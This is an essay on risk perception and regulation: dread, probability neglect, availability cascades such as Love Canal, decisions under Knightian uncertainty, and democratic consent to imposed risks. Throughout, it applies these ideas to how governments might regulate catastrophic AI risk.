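People tend to overestimate their control over risks. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) cite studies in which the great majority of people thought they were better drivers than average. Bad drivers make trip after trip without an accident, so experience seems to confirm their skill. Correcting this mistake would give people more reason to worry about driving, but no reason to worry less about risks they don't control, such as a bridge collapsing. Educating people about risk therefore won't always reduce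 public fear.

Control can also mean being able to stop the harm after it starts. A manufacturer can recall a car with faulty brakes, but nobody could recall an AI system that had permanently escaped human control. If two hazards have the same expected deaths on today's evidence, the regulator has good reason to be stricter about the irreversible one, because a wrong estimate would do more damage there.

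Unfamiliarity is less useful as a separate reason for caution. A well-studied chemical that kills 1,000 people a year causes the same expected number of deaths as a new one with a 99 percent chance of being harmless and a 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 a year. If the new chemical would kill quickly, a regulator could allow it on a small scale and ban it at the first sign of harm, which makes it the better choice. If the deaths would come 20 years later, as they can with carcinogens, millions of people might be exposed before anyone noticed. The regulator therefore needs to consider how uncertain the estimate is and how soon an error would show. Penalising the chemical further for being new would then count the same concern twice.

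Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, reports that novelty carries little weight in perceived risk. In the earlier paper, adding a measure of how "unnatural" a hazard seems considerably improved the psychometric model. Being unnatural doesn't make a hazard more deadly, as radon, a deadly natural gas, shows, so people who treat it as a sign of danger are mistaken. But some of them may call a hazard "unnatural" because somebody created it and could have prevented it, and a government can reasonably care about that.

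### Unequal exposure and future generations

A product might cause 1,000 deaths a year spread evenly among its 100 million users, giving each a risk of 1 in 100,000. Or all 1,000 deaths might fall on 100,000 people who live near the factories, giving each a risk of 1 in 100, while customers elsewhere get the benefits. Someone who objects more strongly to the second arrangement isn't misjudging the hazard. British regulators also consider how risk is distributed when they limit the risk to any one member of the public to 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundredth of the risk to people near the factories. People can still be wrong about who is exposed or who benefits, and those beliefs can be checked.

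Human extinction would kill everyone, so the danger would be shared fairly evenly, but the benefits of taking that risk might not be. Whether the people exposed have agreed to it is another question, more about rights than perception.

Harm to future generations is also mostly a question of value. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 8 million annual chance of extinction means 1,000 expected deaths a year, the same as the separate accidents. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for people never to exist, so two well-informed citizens could differ enormously on how much worse this makes extinction. A regulator that counts only the people alive today is also making a value judgement, because it gives future people a weight of zero. Long-lived nuclear waste raises a simpler problem, since it could injure people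 who will be born whatever the regulator decides.

### Dread as a harm

Suppose two hazards each kill 1,000 people a year and differ only in that 10 million people lie awake worrying about one of them. Regulators commonly count noise and bad smells as harms, and constant worry can be worse than either. People also act on their fears, such as by moving house or refusing a useful medical scan. On this argument, dread is a harm even when it rests on a mistake, and a government that could prevent it should give it some weight.

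The usual reply is that governments should relieve mistaken fears with information. If a leaflet would end the worry, closing a safe plant would waste money that could save lives elsewhere. Counting dread in full would also reward anyone who spread fear to get a technology banned.

This reply is persuasive where information works, but information often doesn't work. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about nuclear waste buried in a salt bed by explaining how unlikely each kind of leak is. The audience may leave thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. Biologists who publicly discussed the remote risks of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s had a similar experience. Many people at first praised them as responsible, but the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and the biologists came to regret raising the subject.

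Officials could probably also make a hazard seem less frightening by changing how they present the facts, without giving anyone a better understanding of it. In one experiment, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average answer of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000.

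An agency could reasonably inform people honestly and then count their remaining distress as a harm separate from deaths. If each of the 10 million worriers would pay $10 a year to be free of the worry, their dread costs $100 million a year. An agency that values preventing a death at $10 million would treat this as equivalent to ten deaths, compared with the 1,000 that the hazard causes directly. Dread of this size could tip a close decision but would seldom justify an expensive ban. The agency should also avoid counting the same concern twice. If people dread a hazard because it could kill a million people, the agency may already have included that possibility in its estimate of the risk.

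A lack of dread does not show that a hazard is safe, either. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found in 1962 that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods that had never happened. Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. People might underestimate an unprecedented AI disaster for the same reason.

### Ratings of AI

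Psychologists have begun to apply similar methods to AI. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. The survey used 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as carrying out medical diagnoses or making political decisions. Each person saw 15 randomly chosen statements and rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be and whether it would be good or bad overall.

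On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated risk at 35 on average and the experts rated it at 19. For usefulness, the public's average was −5 and the experts' was 15. The researchers used regression to estimate how strongly each person's average risk and benefit ratings predicted their overall view of AI. The weights were −0.36 for risk and 0.70 for benefit among the public, and −0.20 and 0.62 among the experts, so benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts.

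The study is good evidence that these experts see less risk and more benefit in AI than the public does, but weaker evidence that they care less about the risks they see. The analysis above, which compares people, seems to show that experts care less about risk. The researchers also compared scenarios, testing whether each group gave worse overall ratings to the scenarios it considered riskier. In that analysis, the weights on risk were almost identical, at −0.50 for the public and −0.48 for the experts, though the experts still gave somewhat more weight to benefit. The two sides in the dispute over Sjöberg's criticism differ in the same way, with one comparing people and the other comparing topics.

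The ratings for extreme scenarios are hard to interpret. The public and the experts both gave "destroys humanity" a lower risk rating than "supervises our private life" (42 against 67 for the public, and 31 against 65 for the experts). Both groups also thought surveillance much more likely, so their risk ratings probably mixed probability with severity. But for the overall rating, people were asked to assume that the development had come true, and the public still rated surveillance (−51) as slightly worse than the destruction of humanity (−43). The experts rated the destruction of humanity at −81 and misuse of AI by criminals at −92.

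It's very unlikely that either group would really prefer extinction. On a six-point scale, a person who has given surveillance the worst score can't give extinction a worse one, and some respondents probably answered quickly or found the question absurd. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a few odd answers could shift the average noticeably. Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as closer to emotional reactions than to considered judgements. They didn't ask for reasons, so the results can't show whether a high risk rating came from a value or a factual mistake.

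People who view AI favourably do not necessarily want weaker rules. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just taken a graduate course in AI. People who expected more benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but this expectation didn't drive their views on how it should be governed. Broader values such as egalitarianism and scepticism about technology were important influences on people's attitudes. A regulator who inferred risk tolerance from public enthusiasm for AI products could therefore badly misjudge it.

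To learn how much catastrophic AI risk people would tolerate, researchers would have to tell them the probability and the number of deaths, then ask which risks they would permit in return for which benefits. Researchers could also compare answers about a catastrophe and a lesser hazard with equal expected deaths to measure how much extra weight, if any, people give to the catastrophe. Asking people for their reasons would help separate those who fear the collapse of society from those who have misread the odds.

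## Probability neglect and availability cascades as objections to fear-driven AI regulation

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that when an outcome stirs strong emotions, people react to how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, had described how a fear can spread through a whole country even though few people have any evidence of their own. These two ideas supply much of the psychology behind Sunstein's case for deferring to experts. They also suggest an objection to regulating AI in response to public fear. That fear may mostly reflect how people react to frightening stories, in which case regulators would learn very little about AI from it.

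### Experiments on probability neglect

Sunstein's main evidence was an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. The bad outcome was a $20 penalty in one version and a painful but harmless electric shock in the other. The median amount people would pay to avoid the penalty was $1 when its chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

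Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of one, but the median answer was about $7. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports that people would pay $19.86 to avoid a certain shock. Raising the probability from 99 to 100 percent therefore seems to have added about $9.86 to the price, while raising it from 1 to 99 percent added only about $3.

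Sunstein tried a more realistic question on 83 law students at the University of Chicago. Each student stated the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and the students read either a plain description of the cancer or a gruesome one. In 2008, Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser repeated the study with 67 law students at Harvard. The average amounts were:

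| Group | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain description | $71 | $194 |
| Chicago, gruesome description | $133 | $241 |
| Harvard, plain description | $59 | $241 |
| Harvard, gruesome description | $212 | $250 |

A tenfold increase in risk should raise these payments about tenfold, but the actual increases were much smaller. At Chicago, the average rose by 173 percent with the plain description and 81 percent with the gruesome one. Sunstein had predicted a difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant. At Harvard, the average quadrupled with the plain description and rose by 18 percent with the gruesome one, a difference that Zeckhauser and Sunstein report as highly significant. They also asked Harvard students how much money they would need to accept a real shock. The median answer was $50, whether the chance was 1 percent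 or 100 percent.

These were small groups of students, and most of them were spending imaginary money. Emotion is also probably not the only cause, since most people have little feel for very small probabilities even when nobody is trying to frighten them. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same premium to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

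Explaining the numbers reduces the effect of outrage somewhat. In a study that compared nuclear waste with radon, outrage about the waste affected people's sense of threat almost as much as a 4,000-fold increase in risk did. After the researchers added comparisons with everyday risks, outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold increase. But this doesn't show that people neglected probability, since some of the outrage may have been a reasonable response to a company putting them at risk.

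### Neglect, risk aversion and the worst case

People can pay more than the expected loss to remove a risk without neglecting probability. Sunstein gives the example of someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, so this person is extremely risk-averse. But if the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $900, risk aversion can't explain it, because the price no longer depends on the probability.

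Neglecting a probability is also different from overestimating it. People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who sees a plane crash on the news and concludes that flying is dangerous has overestimated the probability, and accurate statistics might help, but someone who neglects probability may accept the statistics and still refuse to fly. Sunstein admits that it is often hard to tell which is happening.

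A person can worry about the worst case and still take its probability into account. Suppose someone objects to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths. A regulator could ask whether they would object as strongly if the chance were 1 in 10 million. If the objection weakens, the person was paying attention to the probability. If it doesn't, they may be neglecting the probability, or they may doubt that anybody knows what it is.

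### How an availability cascade works

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people repeat it in public. Kuran and Sunstein divide it into informational and reputational parts. In the informational part, people who know little about a hazard rely on what others appear to believe.

This can happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and many evaluators each run a private test that is right two times in three. They announce their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but doesn't see the test results behind them.

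The first evaluator's test comes out "dangerous", which makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of danger, so the evaluator says "dangerous". The second gets the same result, and the odds rise to 4 to 1. The third evaluator's test comes out "safe". This halves the odds to 2 to 1, which still favours danger, so the third evaluator sensibly says "dangerous" too. The fourth can work out that the third would have said this whatever the test showed, so the fourth learns nothing from it and is in the same position as the third was. So is everyone after that. A hundred evaluators could declare the model dangerous even if 98 of their tests had come out "safe".

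If the first two evaluators disagree, the odds return to even and the process restarts with the next two. When the model is safe, a pair has a 1 in 9 chance of both being wrong and a 4 in 9 chance of both being right, so a long line of evaluators will settle on the wrong verdict about one time in five. If all 100 evaluators published their test results instead, the majority would be wrong less than one time in 1,000. The false agreement is also fragile because it rests on only two tests, so two later evaluators could bring the odds back to even by publishing "safe" results.

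In the reputational part of a cascade, people say things they don't fully believe to win approval or avoid criticism. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a resident who doubts that a waste dump is dangerous but endorses the alarm to avoid seeming stupid or callous. The next resident doesn't know about these doubts and takes the apparent agreement as evidence of danger. Officials may overstate a danger to protect themselves in case the public later comes to believe in it.

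Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to set off cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They can work for campaign groups, companies or governments, and many sincerely believe what they say. For example, environmental groups publicise oil spills to win tighter rules, and companies publicise huge jury awards to win limits on lawsuits. Cascades can also do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is the American civil rights movement.

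### Love Canal

Their main example of a harmful cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal there. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were built on and around the site. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and newspapers began to report that residents feared for their health. Tests found carcinogens in nearby basements at low levels, which the EPA did not consider threatening.

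Lois Gibbs, a resident who had read the newspaper stories, took a petition door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. In August 1978, the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and tried to move pregnant women and children under two. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to move 239 families. Kuran and Sunstein think reputational pressure was strong by this point, because anyone who questioned the danger risked fierce criticism.

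In 1980, a study for the Justice Department reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it to the press before EPA scientists had reviewed it, and other scientists later dismissed it as flawed. That May, residents held two EPA officials hostage. The next day, President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994, Congress had allocated a total of $13.6 billion.

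According to Kuran and Sunstein, follow-up studies by New York's health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and a large EPA study in 1982 found "no evidence of environmental contamination". They conclude that nobody has proved the site ever posed a significant risk. In their view, the government could have saved far more lives by improving people's diet and exercise, and for less money than Superfund cost.

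Gibbs drew the opposite lesson, writing in a 1998 edition of a book on the episode that government protects people from such poisoning only when they force it to. Some later evidence is also less reassuring. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin et al., 2011) found more premature births than expected among children born at Love Canal before the evacuation, though this doesn't prove the chemicals were responsible.

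Finding no increase in cancer would not show that the site was safe, either. Suppose 1,000 residents each faced an added 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk of cancer, a level the US Supreme Court has suggested regulators could treat as significant. That would add one expected case to the roughly 400 that 1,000 Americans would get anyway, and no study could detect the difference.

The residents' reasoning at the time was also better than the story of a mass delusion suggests. When the state said that pregnant women and toddlers should leave, Gibbs reasonably asked what the dump would do to everyone else. Love Canal is good evidence that alarm can go beyond what the science supports and survive attempts to correct it. In 1980, a panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, which made almost no difference to the alarm. But the case is much weaker evidence that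 the residents had nothing to fear.

### Testing the objection for AI

A critic of AI regulation could combine the two ideas to argue that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, but people fear it because they can picture it vividly and don't think about the odds. On this argument, the fear then spreads because people repeat it, without anyone finding new evidence. The critic would conclude that governments should discount the fear, because rules that respond to it would cost more than they are worth.

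The probability-neglect objection depends largely on whether a catastrophe is very unlikely. A person who would pay $8 to avoid a shock at any probability pays too much when the chance is 1 percent and too little when it is 99 percent. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that people who neglect probability respond too weakly to likely dangers. Many AI researchers who have stated a probability of catastrophe put it at several percent or more. If they are right, people who ignore the probability will probably worry too little.

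The risk of human extinction from AI would not be trivial even if its probability were tiny. A 1 in a million chance of extinction means thousands of expected deaths. Sunstein's examples of overreaction include the panic over shark attacks in the summer of 2001, but sharks kill few people even in a bad year.

The critic can reply that the researchers' estimates may also come from a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades, which spread within a group whose members mostly talk to one another. This could happen among safety researchers who fear a catastrophe or among engineers who dismiss the idea. If 100 people put the risk at 5 percent because two respected colleagues did, a regulator learns about as much from their estimates as from the original two.

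The claim that people fear AI because they can picture the disaster is harder to defend, because nobody can remember a human extinction. Films might substitute for memories. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear disaster, strengthened the public reaction to the Three Mile Island accident, which happened the month the film was released. But films about killer machines may also make the danger look like science fiction.

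Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which AI risks would move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk, including human extinction, scored lowest overall but ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

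This result would be surprising if terrifying images of extinction were driving the demand for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger outside their own experience. However, the test only ranked messages against each other, so the theme that came last could still have persuaded many people. It also measured what would make people act, not what they fear. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Fear of a catastrophe seems widespread but not very motivating.

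Other AI risks look more likely to set off a cascade. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They want to mobilise the public, and they see value in vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". They hope concern about everyday harms will create demand for measures against AI risks more generally. This is very close to what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurship. A critic could reasonably worry that this strategy would lead to strict laws on chatbots for children and do little about catastrophic risk.

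The timing of public concern in 2026 fits the cascade model better. Prominent figures warned about AI shortly before surveys showed wide concern, which is consistent with people taking their beliefs from well-known speakers. It is also consistent with the speakers having good evidence and people reasonably trusting them, or with everyone reacting to more capable AI systems. Polls had already found a majority of people worried in 2025, which suggests that the 2026 warnings did not start the concern.

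### Cascades of complacency

In the evaluator example, the same arithmetic applies to a dangerous model. About one time in five, a long line of evaluators would end up agreeing that it was safe. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can work in this direction, and note that people across an entire nation may believe their environment is clean simply because everyone else seems to think so.

Among AI developers, complacency could spread through actions as well as words. A company that gets a worrying result from a safety test might see that three competitors have already released similar models, infer that their tests went well, and release its own. The second and third competitors may have made the same inference about the first. The problem could get worse if employees keep quiet about their doubts to avoid seeming disloyal or hysterical.

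People can also neglect a probability by treating it as zero. Sunstein mentions a study in which 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 1 in 4 million per trip. Over 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1 in 80. A developer who rounds the risk of each new model down to zero could make the same mistake.

### Choosing without a probability

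The complaint that people ignore probabilities assumes that someone knows those probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers what regulators should do when nobody knows them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

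One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, a person either receives $100 or gets shot. With option B, the person receives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea how likely these outcomes are would be wise to choose B.

The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin was most plausible when three conditions hold:

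- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could have results that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, which stops regulators from banning a technology because of an invented disaster. Extinction is unacceptable, and its probability is at least very hard to estimate. But people do care about the gains from AI, and Sunstein warns that eliminating every worst case would also sacrifice extraordinary improvements in health, safety and wealth.

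Sunstein examines four objections to maximin. One is that maximin is trivial because it is convincing only when precautions cost almost nothing. Sunstein agrees that real precautions are costly, so he thinks regulators have to consider how much they would give up. Some economists object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, but this assumes the person knows the probabilities. Others, including Milton Friedman, have denied that Knight's kind of uncertainty exists, since people's choices imply probabilities. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices imply probabilities too, but that doesn't make them a good guide to the world. He gives most weight to the objection that complete uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

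A rough range of probabilities can be enough to justify a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard would cost $100 billion and the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. Saving 8 billion people would be worth $80,000 trillion, so the safeguard would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 800,000. A regulator who put that chance between 1 and 10 percent, and expected the safeguard to remove a thousandth of it, would not need a more precise estimate. The same arithmetic could justify almost any safeguard against almost any story about extinction, so the regulator would still need evidence that the threat is realistic and the safeguard would help.

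Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other and avoiding it doesn't mean losing very large benefits. By this standard, requiring outside safety tests that delay a release by a few months is much easier to justify than a permanent ban. He adds that a society that tried to eliminate every uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left to spend on harms it knew to be likely. But Sunstein, who did the most to turn probability neglect into an argument against public fear, still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example.

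### Telling a cascade from justified alarm

A regulator who detects a cascade has not shown that the alarm is mistaken. The evaluators in the example settle on the right verdict four times out of five. But a cascade does mean that the number of worried people is poor evidence of how serious the danger is. Several questions can help a regulator to tell a cascade from alarm that has independent evidence behind it:

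- Do the people raising the alarm have their own evidence? Ten reports that rely on the same study add little to that study.
- Did people become worried separately? Kuran and Sunstein don't count it as a cascade when millions of people react independently to the same event.
- Do people say the same thing in private? If concern is much lower in anonymous surveys than in public statements, social pressure is probably inflating it. If concern is higher in anonymous surveys, pressure may be hiding it.
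- Does the level of concern depend on the probability? A pollster can tell half of a sample that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 and the other half that it is 1 in a million, then compare their answers.
- Do people respond to new evidence? At Love Canal, expert reviews that found no serious health effects barely reduced the alarm.
- Who chose the best-known examples, and are they typical?
- Would claims that AI is safe pass the same tests? If several companies call their models safe, a regulator should find out how many of them ran their own tests and ask to see the results.

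## Consent to imposed risk: the democratic argument

Suppose an explosives engineer stores dynamite in the cellar of a terraced house and correctly calculates that it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year. The family next door couldn't do this calculation, but they can still complain that nobody asked them, and the engineer can't answer that complaint by showing that the number is right.

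Even if experts estimated every risk perfectly, they might still have no right to impose one, so this argument doesn't depend on lay people noticing things experts miss. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette compares imposing a risk to medical treatment. A doctor may know much more than a patient about a risky treatment, and the patient may misjudge the danger, but the doctor still needs consent from the patient or the patient's representative. She concludes that imposing a hazard is justifiable only if the people affected have given free, informed consent and receive compensation, however experts define the hazard.

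### The premises

For a risk that everyone bears, the argument has three premises:

- Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people owes them a justification.
- When everyone is exposed, nobody can obtain each person's consent.
- The nearest substitute is authorisation through a collective procedure in which the people exposed have a say.

A defender of the technocratic view could justify imposing the risk by arguing that if a technology will prevent more deaths than it causes, and everyone has the same chance of being saved or killed, each person is safer with it. The democratic reply is that having a good reason to do something to people is different from having their permission. Permission is sometimes unnecessary, as when paramedics treat an unconscious patient, but a government deciding whether to license a technology usually has time to ask the public.

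The claim that individual consent is impossible is hard to dispute. Suppose each resident of a town of 100,000 people has a 99.99 percent chance of agreeing to a new chemical works. If they decide independently, the chance that all agree is about 1 in 22,000.

The claim about collective authorisation is more doubtful, because losing a vote isn't the same as consenting. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists acceptable risk thresholds among the hard questions of value that democratic processes could help to settle. It describes the goal as legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair and well considered even if they disagree with the result. This may be the most that a large society can achieve on any subject. But people who lose a vote on taxes can hope to reverse the decision at the next election, while a vote to allow the release of an AI system can't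 be reversed if the system permanently escapes human control.

### Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks

The best-known evidence that people treat chosen and imposed risks differently comes from a 1969 paper by the engineer Chauncey Starr. He compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits in dollars and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones.

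Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis with the same data and found little support for any fixed ratio. The evidence on involuntary risks was four data points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Many people would call the first two at least partly voluntary. Starr had not estimated any benefit for natural hazards, so the position of that point on the graph was arbitrary. Starr also estimated that electricity was worth about $1,000 per person, while another method gave about $100.

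Otway and Cohen then left out natural hazards and fitted new curves. Starr had thought that accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of benefit for both voluntary and involuntary activities. In the new curves, it rose with the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Because these exponents differ, the curves cross, and the ratio of accepted voluntary risk to accepted involuntary risk depends on the level of benefit.

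Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the ability to avoid exposure are important to whether people accept a risk, and the psychometric studies also suggest this. People probably do demand more protection from imposed risks, but a regulator shouldn't rely on the factor of 1,000.

Starr's method is also an awkward basis for an argument about consent, because it assumes that people accepted the risks they lived with. Shrader-Frechette points out that some of those risks may have been imposed on unwilling victims. Even perfect data on people's preferences wouldn't prove they have a right to refuse a risk.

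### Consent under pressure

Shrader-Frechette doubts that individual consent to serious risks is always free, for example when workers take dangerous jobs for higher pay. The people best able to give informed consent are well educated and have other options, so they rarely take these jobs. In the Appalachian coalfields, absentee companies controlled 80 percent of the land and mineral rights as well as the jobs, and many residents had to choose between mining, unemployment and leaving home. Shrader-Frechette makes a similar point about poor towns that accept toxic waste dumps, and compares these cases to offering prisoners early release for joining risky medical experiments.

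The same problem can affect a whole country. If a parliament approves a dangerous AI system mainly because it fears that a rival state will build one first, its approval is weaker evidence that the public finds the risk worthwhile.

### If everyone had a veto

Every car journey imposes a small risk on pedestrians, so requiring consent for every imposed risk would stop almost all activity. Even a less extreme rule could block many projects. Shrader-Frechette cites a poll in which only 10 to 12 percent of Americans would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or a hazardous waste facility. In the ten years before the book appeared, public opposition defeated about half of the attempts to site oil refineries in the United States.

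Collective authorisation avoids this problem because it doesn't give each person a veto. A parliament can also approve a whole class of risks, such as driving, under general rules.

A veto can also impose risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If one household could block a reactor and the country burned coal instead, the household would avoid the reactor's risk while other people faced the risk from coal pollution. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates.

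This reply is weaker when blocking a technology leaves people exposed to a natural danger. Delaying an AI system might mean that people die of diseases it would have helped cure, but no company caused those diseases. Defenders of the consent argument generally think that imposing a risk is worse than failing to remove one. Someone who sees no moral difference between the two will care about consent mainly when it leads to better results.

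### Majorities and minorities

A national majority could vote to put a dangerous plant next to a small town and enjoy the benefits elsewhere. A low national average risk would hide the danger to the town. Shrader-Frechette adds that the same exposure can be more dangerous for children, the elderly and people who have already absorbed other carcinogens. People have civil rights as individuals, so she asks why protection from risk should depend on an average.

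One solution is a limit on individual risk, such as Britain's. Negotiation can also help if the people at risk are easy to identify. In Tennessee, local opinion on a proposed nuclear waste storage site shifted from net negative to net positive after a citizens' task force began negotiating over safeguards and compensation.

Extinction would affect everyone, so a majority couldn't shift the risk onto a minority. But the majority could still overrule people who thought the benefits weren't worth the risk. No one could compensate the victims afterwards, so Shrader-Frechette's condition of compensation could only be met in advance.

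### Uninformed and unstable opinion

Critics can also object that most people know too little about nuclear power or AI for their consent to mean much. Shrader-Frechette accepts that surveys are an unreliable guide to acceptable risk, because some people have irrational fears and others don't recognise serious dangers.

In medicine, ignorance affects acceptance and refusal differently. A patient who agrees to an operation without understanding the risks hasn't given valid consent, but a competent patient may refuse it even for a bad reason. If the same rule applied to the public, a government couldn't rely on uninformed enthusiasm for a technology but would have to respect uninformed opposition. The comparison is imperfect because a patient who refuses treatment mostly affects their own health, while voters who reject a safe technology also deny its benefits to other people. That effect on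 others is a good reason to inform people before asking them to decide, but not to exclude them, since voters also decide on wars and budgets that few of them have studied.

Public opinion on risk is probably more stable than critics suggest. Americans ranked hazards by risk in almost the same order in 2013 as in the 1970s. Views on a specific proposal may change faster, especially after an accident, so an authorisation should rest on more than one poll.

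### Sizewell B and the tolerability of risk

Britain tried to give the public a role in deciding how much nuclear risk to tolerate. From January 1983 to March 1985, the barrister Sir Frank Layfield held a public inquiry into the state-owned electricity company's plan to build a pressurised water reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (Layfield, 1987) assessed the reactor's safety and recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. As HSE later recounted, Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk" but that people had too little information to understand how regulators judged safety. The guidelines were supposed to give the public, experts and Parliament something to respond to.

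This was a new idea. According to HSE, people had tended to regard the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. Some experts said openly that public discussion only provoked objections to things that didn't really bother anyone.

HSE published the first version of its tolerability document on 4 February 1988. By then the energy secretary had already approved Sizewell B, as Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, shows. The main levels in the 1988 document and its 1992 revision were:

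| Annual level | What it applied to | How HSE arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | A worker's risk of death | The most that large groups of workers in any British industry ordinarily faced |
| 1 in 10,000 | The risk to a member of the public from any large plant | A tenth of the level for workers, and about the same as the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | The risk to a member of the public from a new nuclear station (added in 1992) | The conclusion of a later public inquiry |
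| 1 in a million | A "broadly acceptable" risk to a member of the public | About the same as the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave |
| 1 in 10,000 | A major accident anywhere in a programme of modern reactors (1988 only) | Comparison with other large hazards, such as the industrial site at Canvey Island |

Like Starr, HSE based these numbers mostly on the risks people already lived with, and it got none of them by asking people what they would tolerate. The level for workers came from trades such as mining and roofing, where Shrader-Frechette's doubts about free consent are strongest. HSE then wrote that it "seems clear" the public's level had to be at least ten times lower, without explaining why ten was enough. With Starr's factor of 1,000, HSE's maximum tolerable risk for the public would have been 1 in a million.

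The consultation was small. Hansard records that people had until 6 May 1988 to comment and that, in July, the energy secretary told Parliament 24 organisations and individuals had done so. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, then accepted its expert advisory committee's view that the proposed levels were tolerable for the planned reactors, provided strict regulation continued. No one sat on HSE's working group as an ordinary member of the public. The group consisted of HSE officials and seven outside advisers, including a psychologist, a professor of software reliability and the chairman of an industrial gas company.

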